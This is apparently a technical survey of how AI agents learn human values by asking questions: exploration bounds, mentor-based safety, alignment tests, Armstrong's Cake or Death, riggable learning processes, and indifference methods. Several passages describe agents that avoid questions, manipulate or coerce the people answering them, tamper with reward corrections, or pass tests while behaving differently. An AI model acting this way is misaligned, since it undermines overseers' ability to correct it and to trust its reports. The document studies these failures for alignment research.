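An agent that will run forever and cares about its long-run average has to keep asking questions, but less and less often. A fixed number of questions is never enough. In the breakfast example, the expected loss from a 5% doubt adds up over endless breakfasts and eventually exceeds any penalty for asking. Asking at a fixed rate forever doesn't work either, because the penalties then grow in proportion to time.

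*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) proves that two exploration methods fail in a problem where the agent must learn about both the world and a person. Each of N options produces outcome 0 or 1 with an unknown probability, and the person has an unknown preference between the two outcomes for each option. The agent sees the outcomes but never its reward. It can ask about one preference at a time, and each question gives a reward of −1. If the agent explores for a fixed period and then acts on what it has learned, its regret grows in proportion to the number of time steps, T, because there is always some chance that it has settled on the wrong option. Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, does no better. It never asks, because the penalty means that asking is never the best action.

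Information-directed sampling allows for this by choosing the mix of actions with the lowest value of:

(expected regret)² ÷ (expected information gained about the world and the person)

The agent can therefore choose a question despite its penalty if the answer teaches it enough. Jeon and Van Roy prove that the regret is at most √(33 ln 4T) × |A|^(3/4) × T^(3/4), where |A| is the number of options and questions combined. The agent achieves this bound without learning θ exactly, which would take infinitely many answers because the preferences are continuous numbers and each answer is a single bit.

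With 16 options and 16 questions, the guaranteed limit on regret is higher than the total reward at stake until the agent has made more than 20 billion choices, so the guarantee is uninformative before then. In simulations of a problem that size, though, regret grew only about as fast as √T. Agents that first tried every option and question 100 or even 500 times still sometimes failed to find the best option. The proof also assumes that the agent has the correct prior and answer model, and that preferences stay fixed.

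A penalty for looking can also keep other standard methods from learning. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they assume anything untested is excellent until they learn otherwise. Here, an optimistic agent rates both coins equally highly, so it keeps taking the nearer one forever, never seeing the reward and learning nothing. Parisi and colleagues' method instead sends the agent to whatever it has tried least often, at gradually longer intervals.

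Discounting can make an agent permanently stop asking, even if its future is endless. If each breakfast counts 10% less than the one before, all future breakfasts together are worth only ten of today's. A perfect answer is then worth 0.5, less than the penalty of 2 for asking, so the assistant never asks. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a similar general result that an agent that plans perfectly by its own beliefs may never learn to act optimally if it thinks exploring would lose too much reward. Designers who want the agent to eventually find the true values may have to make it ask more than it would choose to.

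### Asking for help before irreversible steps

These regret guarantees don't prevent an early catastrophe, because they assume that the agent can recover from any single mistake. Several recent papers drop this assumption and give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted system that can show it what to do. The agent then has to do nearly as well as the mentor while needing help less and less often, but it doesn't have to learn θ.

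Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assign each action a probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which should be close to that of the mentor it can ask for help. The agent never sees the probabilities. When it asks, it sees only what the mentor would do.

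A proof shows that, in general, an agent that asks only a few questions cannot reliably avoid catastrophe. For example, situations could be points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe. The other is most dangerous in the middle of the section, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. The mentor always knows the safe action and so would never cause a catastrophe, but the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must therefore guess in at least 9,000 sections. Over a million steps spread evenly along the line, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000.

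Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that similar situations call for similar actions, in the sense that copying what the mentor did in another situation adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent then uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. It asks for help at random times, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be.

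Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn high reward in a world where some actions permanently close off others. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the total reward each earns, so an agent in Hell is penalized for every step it spends there.

Ebtekar and Cohen instead describe an agent that considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is large, although rewards in its environment always lie between 0 and 1. After long experience of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. When its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn strategies it might otherwise have missed.

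The table shows how the guarantees grow with the number of steps T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here, n is the number of features that describe a situation.

| Guarantee | Shortfall compared with the mentor | Use of the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | total chance of catastrophe higher by T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | total reward lower by T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions |
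| Ebtekar and Cohen | noticeably worse on about T^(2/3) steps | about T^(2/3) steps |

The 2024 result limits harm in the strongest sense, because the total added risk of catastrophe shrinks as the planned run gets longer. An agent with a long planned run is more careful from the beginning. But the added risk falls very slowly if situations have many features. Halving it takes a run about eight times as long with one feature, and about two million times as long with ten. In the 2025 version with ten features, the formula implies that the agent asks for help on about half of the first million steps. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and recognizing unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

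Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does not need a measure of similarity. They prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that a short computer program can detect unless a mentor has caused it first. But the L required doubles with every extra bit in the program's length, and nobody can compute the agent's beliefs. The agent avoids good new things as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve anything its mentors can't.

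All three guarantees depend on how good the mentor is, because an agent that matches a careless mentor is careless too. Plaut and colleagues cite a result by Kosoy (2019) in which the agent can do better than its mentor in the long run, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes a finite number of possible situations and hypotheses.

If no mentor is available, the agent can only hold back. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can always decline to act and get a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1 but could lose any amount. The agent can learn when to act if new situations are often close to familiar ones. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and its average regret can't shrink to zero.

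### Checking that the agent has the right values

A designer usually can't look inside an agent and compare its θ with the true one. Brown and colleagues reverse the questioning and have a person test the robot. They count a robot as ε-aligned if, from every state, its policy earns within ε of the best possible total under the person's reward function. The robot's own reward function can differ from the person's. Doubling every reward, for example, wouldn't change the robot's behavior.

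A test can therefore be much shorter than a full description of the robot's values. Suppose the robot's reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w′. Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted total of each feature that the person's best policy would collect after taking action a in state s. For every state, every best action a and every worse action b, the test checks that:

w′ · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

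The tester can drop many of these checks because they are redundant. In one grid world, the person wants the robot to reach a goal quickly without entering water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions: whether it prefers going to the goal over crossing more land, and whether it prefers crossing land over crossing water.

The checks require a strict preference because an indifferent robot might behave well once and badly the next time. For the same reason, watching a robot's actions can't prove exact alignment. A robot whose reward is zero everywhere may choose the right action in every test by chance.

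Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can verify ε-alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward function. Learning the robot's whole reward function would take more tests as the number of states grows. But each of the two tests gives the tester a lot of information, because it is a specially built environment in which the tester sees the robot's complete policy. The tester also has to know their own reward function exactly, and the robot has to act optimally under its own reward function.

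Real people can't write down their reward functions, so Brown and colleagues also tried building a test from people's preferences between pairs of car trajectories. With a simulated person, one test of six questions, chosen from 100 preferences, classified every robot correctly. A pilot test built from real people's preferences was right 72% of the time. Even a perfect test of this kind would work only if the robot answered according to the values it acts on. Otherwise, it could pass by giving the expected answers and then behave differently.

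## Why might an agent avoid a question or steer towards an easier answer?

All the guarantees above treat an answer as information about values that exist whether or not the agent asks. But when an agent works while it is still learning, the answer also determines what will count as success. If one answer would leave it with an easy job and another with a hard one, its scoring may favour getting the easy answer or not asking at all.

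*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) recommends that an agent learn what people want as it works, rather than follow a reward function that designers fix at the start, partly because the agent can then ask them about outcomes it is unsure of. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, warns that a capable agent could also steer the replies. It could choose whom to ask, wait until people were tired, use ambiguous words or leading questions, offer bribes, make threats, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions. A small error in the formula for updating its values is enough to give the agent a reason to do this.

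### Three faults in Cake or Death

Armstrong's agent weighs several candidate utility functions. Write C(u) for the statement that u is the correct one. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of:

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u u(w) P(C(u) | w)

Here e is the evidence so far, and w is a "world", meaning a complete course of events, including any question the agent asks and the reply it gets. In Armstrong's version of Cake or Death, the agent gives even odds to two candidate utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and its programmer answers its questions.

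The "naive" problem arises if the designer writes P(C(u) | e, a) in place of P(C(u) | w). The weights then depend on what the agent knows and does now, but not on the reply. The agent foresees that it will obey the programmer, yet it scores both outcomes with its present 50–50 weights, so a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5:

- Ask: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.0
- Don't ask, and kill three people: 1.5

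The agent avoids asking because it judges its later actions by its current values, so any change in those values looks like a loss. Armstrong notes that this error is obvious in a toy model but easy to make elsewhere without realising.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot with the same fault. The robot pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and walking past the user would correct it. If the robot plans using its current reward function and foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour, it walks around the user and gathers rocks.

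With the right formula, asking is worth 2, as in the POMDP version of the puzzle. But a "sophisticated" problem remains if the agent has worked out that the programmer would answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, make one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its weights stay at 50–50, and it can kill three people and score 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

The same fault can make an agent too eager to ask. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would raise its score from 1.5 to 3, so it would give up as much as 1.5 points to hear an answer it could already predict.

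Ordinary evidence doesn't behave like this, because a Bayesian agent's possible later beliefs average out to its present one. An agent that knows what it will believe tomorrow should believe it today. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values, under the name "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u and every action a:

E[P(C(u)) after a] = P(C(u))

Asking can move the agent from 50% to certainty only if it thinks both answers are equally likely. An agent that is sure the programmer would say "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

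This rule isn't enough when a single remark combines values and facts. In Armstrong's next version, the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and it will learn which is the easy one before it acts. With 50–50 weights, it plans to make three of the easy thing and expects to score 1.5. Suppose it is about to overhear a reliable person say that the right thing is the hard one. If it hears this, it will make one of the right thing and score 1, so it would rather not hear. Yet the remark isn't evidence for either cake or death, so the agent gives each 50% whether it listens or not, which satisfies the rule.

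Good's argument that free information never hurts doesn't apply to this agent. The agent scores higher by its own formula if it doesn't hear the answer, because its weights then stay at 50–50 while it makes three of the easy item.

Armstrong therefore extends the rule to hold given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h) after a] = P(C(u) | h)

If the agent would rule out death after learning both that death is easy and what the remark was, it must now rule out death as soon as it learns that death is easy, so avoiding the remark no longer helps. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, or whether the condition is too strong to be useful.

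An agent that meets the condition seeks information about values only to make better decisions. Designers may want it to seek more information than that, at least early on, but if they add a separate reward for learning, the agent might avoid someone who is likely to contradict what other people have told it, since the contradiction would undo some of its learning.

### The child who asks a parent

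Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give general definitions that cover these puzzles. They define a learning process as any rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R, based on the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. This definition includes both sensible rules and absurd ones, such as a rule that lets the agent write down its own reward function.

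One example is a child who wonders whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer decides the matter. Success as a banker comes more easily, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor one gives 1. The rule that the parent's answer decides stays the same, but the child's beliefs about the parents determine whether the child can abuse it.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
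|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

A process is unriggable if the agent can't change the expected reward function by choosing its actions. In symbols, the following average has to be the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onwards:

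Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) R

A learning process is riggable if the agent can steer the result by choosing whom to ask. For example, a child who knows that its parents would recommend different careers, and which career each would recommend, learns nothing by asking one of them and is in effect choosing the career itself.

Uninfluenceable is a stricter standard. It requires some fixed link P(R | μ) between each possible environment μ and the right reward function. The agent's probabilities must then be exactly what it gets by working out which environment it is in:

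P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

If the parents always agree, the right career is a fact about the child's world, and either parent can reveal it. If their answers are independent, there is no such fact. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, while a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is right. The world is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which career is right.

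This difference matters even though the child can't shift the odds. Armstrong and colleagues show why with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without changing sides, so that it earns its reward for a black win when playing white and for a white win when playing black. Whether or not it swaps, it has a 50% chance of getting the reward function for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the reward functions and then deliberately loses.

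The swap would violate Armstrong's condition about facts. If the coin lands on white, swapping cuts the chance that a white win is the right goal from 100% to zero. The overall average doesn't show this because the swap has the opposite effect when the coin lands on black.

### What the theorems establish

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker form. For any unriggable process, one can build an uninfluenceable process with the same expected rewards, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

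In the second result, the original and rewritten processes lead to the same behaviour, so rewriting the chess example this way wouldn't stop the agent from throwing games. The rewritten process can also involve reward functions that nobody proposed. In the example of the child with independent parents, if both would say "banker", the rewritten process rewards 1.5 times success as a banker minus 0.5 times success as a doctor.

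A riggable process can make an agent do something that is worse for every goal it is considering. The child, for example, knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If both reward functions lose 1 when the child asks the mother, asking the father is better by 1 whichever career is right. But the child compares 10 − 1 = 9 from asking the mother with 1 from asking the father, so it asks the mother, as it would for any penalty below 9.

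Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. If the process is riggable, the reward functions can always be reassigned, with the rest of the process unchanged, so that the best policy accepts such a loss. A designer who has not seen a riggable system do this may just have been lucky with the choice of rewards.

A proper learning process doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right thing. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a summary of the 2020 paper, gives the example of an AI that meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If the AI must immediately ask one guard at random and believe the reply, the process counts as proper learning, although it leads to the wrong conclusion half the time. A more careful AI first works out which guard is honest and then asks that one. This seems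 better, but the AI can rig the process. If the AI realises that the honest guard is about to say "cake", but the AI would find death easier, it can leave before asking or force the guard to say "death".

An agent can still manipulate people when its learning process is uninfluenceable. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Holtman describes a process that always concludes that the agent should maximise how much its teacher smiles. This process is uninfluenceable because nothing the agent does can change that conclusion, but the agent has an incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from changing which goal it learns, but that goal can still be a bad one.

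### The robot that asks its parents

Armstrong and colleagues put the career example on a 4 × 3 grid. Money lies one square north of a robot's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money earns 10 if banking is the right career, the stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is, and every move subtracts 0.1. The robot asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer determines which career it treats as right. If it never asks, it continues to assign each career a 50% probability of being right.

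The experiment compares this robot with a "counterfactual" one, for which the right career is whatever the mother would name if the robot went straight to her. Armstrong and colleagues also judge both robots by the mother's answer. They trained each robot 1,000 times with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The robots knew in advance how likely each combination of answers was.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary robot learns to do | Reward by its own scoring | True reward | True reward of the counterfactual robot |
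|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, at even odds | asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary robot knows what the mother will say but can't treat banking as certain until it hears her, so it takes five moves to reach the money instead of one. Going straight to the money would have been better for either career.

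The second case is the sophisticated Cake or Death problem again. If the robot asked the father and fetched the stethoscope, it would score 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it keeps its 50–50 weights and scores the money at 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, even though it knows that both parents would tell it to be a doctor. The money is actually worth nothing, and the robot loses 0.1 by reaching it.

In the third case, the robot asks the father because he is nearer, which saves two moves. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the robot then earns −0.3. When they agree, it averages 5.2, so its true average is 2.45. The average is this low because the designers treated the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the same robot would have earned 5.2. The robot picks its adviser by distance, which is harmful if the nearer adviser is the worse one. The refusal to ask doesn't depend on which parent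 is the authority, since both would have said the same thing.

A reader can work out each of these policies by hand from the rule and the distances. The runs confirm that an ordinary learning algorithm finds them without anyone programming the robot to be evasive. The experiment does not estimate how often large trained systems behave this way.

### Does a fixed hidden value solve the problem?

Abel and colleagues offered their POMDP partly as a reply to Armstrong, and they point to two differences. First, the agent's objective never changes, only its belief about what the objective rewards, so the agent can't make its task easier by avoiding information. Second, the right utility function is a hidden fact that affects what the agent observes, so the agent can't predict what its companion will say without also predicting which utility function is right.

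This does remove the sophisticated problem. If the companion always tells the truth, an agent that is sure of hearing "cake" must already be sure that baking is right. Killing is then worth 0 and baking 1, whether or not the agent asks. The agent can be sure of hearing "cake" and still be 50–50 about whether baking is right only if it thinks the companion would say "cake" regardless. The answer is then no evidence either way, so the agent ignores it and kills three people, but it has no reason to avoid asking.

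The POMDP also covers the overheard remark. Suppose the right thing is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the agent will hear truthfully which it is. It will score 3 if the right thing is easy and 1 if it is hard, for an average of 2, compared with 1.5 if it doesn't listen. The agent therefore does better on average by listening, even though it may learn that the right thing is hard.

A commenter on *Cake, or death!* traced the fault to what Armstrong means by a world. If a world contains only what actually happens, it contains no answer when the agent never asks. But if it also specifies what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies, it includes the programmer's answer even when the agent doesn't ask. The hidden state in the POMDP has much the same effect.

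The reply rests on two assumptions that a designer can easily break. One is that the agent's actions can't change θ. In Abel and colleagues' model, asking returns the agent to the same hidden state, but nothing in the definition of a POMDP requires this. Let the agent have a talk with its companion before it asks, and let the talk turn a companion who values cake into one who values death with probability x. The chance that killing is right rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5x, and the agent now expects:

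3 × (0.5 + 0.5x) + 1 × (0.5 − 0.5x) = 2 + x

Without the talk, the agent expects a reward of 2, so it will try to persuade its companion whenever the penalty for doing so is less than x. Persuasion moves the world into a state where the agent's reward function gives a higher reward. The function itself never changes, and the agent updates its beliefs correctly throughout. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this possibility as a separate topic.

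The reply also assumes that an answer is evidence about θ and not what makes θ true. This holds if a person will probably say "cake" because she wants cake, but not if the agent's rule is that cake is right if she says "cake". Under that rule, there is nothing to discover before she speaks, and the agent has a reason to influence what she says. The parent-asking robots follow a rule of this type, yet Armstrong and colleagues describe them as acting in a POMDP, with 12 positions and three possible beliefs. Protection against such influence therefore comes from how the designer connects answers to values, not from calling the problem a POMDP.

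The second rule, "Do what the user says she wants", is tempting because it is simple to write and needs no answer model. A rule that treats her words as evidence does need one. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to supply that model, because the agent never observes θ or the true rewards and so can't learn it from data.

An incorrect answer model causes a different error. An agent that believes people always report their values truthfully also believes it can't change their reports, so it has no reason to threaten anyone to get a better answer. But if it frightens someone by accident, it will take her frightened "yes" as sincere. Everitt and colleagues note that the Boltzmann model of human choice doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with.

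They also set out what an agent that learns about a fixed θ would try to do to its user's answers. Its only reason to influence them is to make them more informative, provided that three things hold:

- the answers affect the world only through what the agent does with them
- the answers tell the agent about θ and nothing else
- the reward doesn't depend on the answers themselves

On the grid of rocks and diamonds, such a robot goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers the right thing. But wanting informative answers can also be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about her preferences. A large enough penalty in the reward function would prevent this, as it would prevent harmful experiments in Cake or Death, but an honest method of learning doesn't supply that penalty.

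### Acting on what people would have said

A designer who can't supply a good answer model can turn to counterfactuals, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. "Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago" gives the agent a fixed goal. "Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" gives the agent a reason to write the message itself. The instruction is safe again if it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

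The general method starts from any learning rule and a default policy π₀. For each possible environment μ, the agent works out what it would have learned by following π₀:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

Since π₀ is fixed, the agent's real actions don't appear in this formula, so the process is uninfluenceable. The counterfactual robot on the grid uses the default "go straight to the mother". If it already knows what she would say, it acts on that without visiting her, but otherwise it still has to go and ask.

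*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to adults, and it identifies them correctly by their looks two times in three. It can also check their ID, at a penalty of 1. A human checks 1% of the other attendees, corrects any wrong wristband, and penalises the robot by 1. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without.

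If half the attendees are adults, the robot earns a reward of about 0.50 per person by giving wristbands only to people who look adult. It earns 0.99 by giving them to everyone, so it gives wristbands to teenagers and then sells those teenagers drinks. The counterfactual version rewards the robot for serving people who would have a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID. Handing out extra wristbands no longer increases the reward, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

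Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate that the default policy in this example would earn −1 per person, so it would be a bad way to run a concert. The low reward doesn't matter, because the robot never has to follow the policy. A default policy only needs to produce a trustworthy answer, but someone has to find one that does.

The method also reduces people's control. If a guard cut the wristband off a drunk adult, the counterfactual robot would still serve him, because he would have had a wristband under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method doesn't suit designers who want to use the wristband to control the robot directly. They offer a variant in which the robot's bar rewards count only for attendees whose ID a human has checked. The human corrects those wristbands, so the robot gains nothing by giving out extra ones. The variant needs random checks that the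 robot can't influence.

Everitt and colleagues raise the related objection that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. This could exclude some of the most useful feedback, such as a complaint about something only the real agent did. The agent must also predict what would have happened, which can take a lot of computation. It can learn to do so only if people respond the same way in the real and imagined cases.

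Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, designers must work carefully in advance, including defining what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This conflicts with the main attraction of learning on the job, which is that designers don't have to get everything right at the start.

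### Paying the agent not to care

The other remedy leaves the learning rule alone and cancels whatever the agent would gain or lose when its values change. In Armstrong's 2015 version, the agent maximises u until it receives a signal to switch to v. Its utility then becomes:

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails)

The last two terms are constants that the agent receives at the moment of the switch. They subtract what it expects to gain under its new values and add what it would have expected to gain under the old ones. The expectation about a failed switch makes sense only if the signal passes through a chance event that has a tiny probability of blocking it.

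In the sophisticated Cake or Death problem, this gives the agent 1.5 if it keeps its 50–50 weights. If it hears "cake", it makes a cake worth 1 and the constants add 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so its total is still 1.5 and it has no reason to avoid the question. Armstrong proves that such an agent acts purely on u before the switch and purely on v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

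The indifferent agent also gains nothing by learning. The POMDP calculation found that a free answer is really worth 0.5 to an agent that can't predict the programmer's reply. But the indifferent agent scores 1.5 whether it hears "cake", hears "death" or never asks, so even the smallest penalty for asking will stop it. Abel and colleagues make this objection too. Armstrong answers that designers can add a preference for learning and calculate its effect precisely, although this destroys the indifference.

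An indifferent agent also does not plan for its future values. Armstrong accepts that it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. An agent that expects to start baking tomorrow would burn all the flour today if that helped slightly with its current task. It may also let the machinery for updating its values deteriorate, or build other agents that lack it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the compensation is fragile, because an agent that deleted the correcting term would neither gain nor lose. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full amount, so that the agent has a small reason to keep the term.

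Everitt and colleagues describe a simpler form of indifference, in which the agent plans as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, this agent passes the user on its way, gets the correction, and then gathers diamonds. It doesn't avoid the user or tamper with its reward. But because it doesn't anticipate the correction, it can't prepare for several possible goals, and it may do damage that an agent uncertain about θ would have avoided.

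*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) has the same aim but presents a different method, which changes an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates. Designers can apply this method to any goal, so they don't first have to build an agent that tries to maximise a human's utility.

How much usefulness a designer must give up to make an agent indifferent depends on the task. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a designer can always make an agent indifferent to part of the world by changing the model it uses for planning. In the extreme case, the designer deletes every reward from that model, which removes the agent's reason to do its job along with its reason to steer anyone's answer.

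## How far can people's answers be trusted, and can the AI's question change them?

Removing an agent's reason to steer people's answers doesn't make those answers accurate. The agent still has to interpret them, and the usual answer model for this is Boltzmann rationality, which some of the assistance games above use for human actions. Under this model, a person chooses option i with probability:

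Pr(i | θ) = exp(β·u(i; θ)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(β·u(j; θ))

Here u(i; θ) is how much she values option i, and β measures her reliability, as before. With two options, only the difference in value matters. If β = 1 and tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee, she says "tea" 73% of the time, which rises to 95% if the difference is 3.

This seems more realistic than the fixed error rates in Cake or Death, and it lets the agent learn how strong a preference is from how consistently someone expresses it. But doubling every value and halving β gives the same predictions, so the agent can't tell from her choices alone whether she cares a lot and answers carelessly or cares less and answers carefully.

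The formula also doesn't specify what people compare when they answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Most methods assume that someone who watches two short clips compares the points collected in each. She may instead compare how well the vehicle was driven, measured by regret, which is the number of points lost relative to the best possible play.

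Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. In the first clip, it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin, for −2 points. In the second, it drives three moves towards the goal, for −3 points. With β = 1, the points version predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first clip. But the detour wastes 5 points overall, so the regret version predicts that 99% will prefer the second. If people choose the second, an agent that assumes they are counting points will conclude that they dislike coins.

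Earlier work that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite found that regret fits people's choices better than points do. In one of their own experiments, untrained people followed the regret version more closely than people trained to count points followed the points version.

### When people misjudge what the AI can do

What a person asks for depends on what she thinks the AI will do with the request. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves, at the bottom of the cupboard, are poor. She wants good tea, but it may not have occurred to her that the robot could use those leaves. She also suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea, not knowing that it can't climb ladders.

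The robot won't learn much by asking "Are you sure that's all you want?" Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the missing parts of a goal reflect what the user believes about the task, as well as what she forgot to mention. She would never think to specify that tea needs water, because she can't imagine making it any other way. The robot therefore has to ask about particular facts, and it uses her plan to choose them:

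1. It simulates her plan in the world as she believes it to be, where the robot can climb. Every fact that is true at the end might be part of her goal, including that the leaves are good and that the robot used a ladder.
2. If it can make all of those facts true in some other way, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise it gives each fact f a weight proportional to exp(−β|C − C_f|). C is the number of steps in her plan, and C_f is the number of steps in the shortest plan that, by her beliefs, would produce tea and also make f true.
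4. It asks about one fact at a time, starting with those whose answers it expects to do most to settle whether her goal is achievable. It stops when it has a plan that covers everything she has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about, or when she confirms something it can't do.

The weights favour facts that explain why she suggested such a long plan. Suppose her plan has five steps and making tea with the nearest leaves has two. With β = 1, good leaves get a weight of 1 if they require all five steps. A fact that the two-step plan would also make true gets only 0.05. Using the ladder gets a high weight too, so the robot has to ask whether she cares about using it. Over ten runs of this example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions.

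Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. It needed no questions in 13 of them and averaged between about 3 and 29 in the others. A program given the true goal answered the questions, so the tests don't show how people would cope with 29 of them. The robot was also given an exact model of what the user believed about it. If that model were wrong, the robot would simulate the wrong result, and what the user wanted might never appear on its list.

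### When people see only part of the outcome

People judge an outcome only by what they have noticed. An assistant can hide things from them, as in the cluster example, but people also miss what is on the screen. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 180 people that an assistant's own questions may make people check its work less carefully.

Participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation, and the other half saw the recommendations straight away. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement that was still visible on the screen. For example, a recommended lock would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

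| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Later reported having noticed the specific flaw | 50% | 40% |

The last difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra acceptance may be justified, because the questions let the assistant match people's tastes. But people who answered questions were less likely to point out a flaw in a part of the task that a question had covered (23%) than in a part that none had covered (37%). Answering a question about installing the lock may have made them feel that the assistant had taken care of installation.

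By these figures, a user's approval is very weak evidence that a recommendation is sound. Suppose half of an assistant's recommendations are sound. When a user accepts one, the chance that it is sound rises only to 61% without questions and 59% with them. More approvals from the same person may not help much, because she is likely to overlook the same flaw again.

### Wording, order and defaults

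The Boltzmann model predicts the same answer however the agent words the question. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the question described how many people each programme would save, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it described the same programmes by how many people would die, only 22% preferred the certain option.

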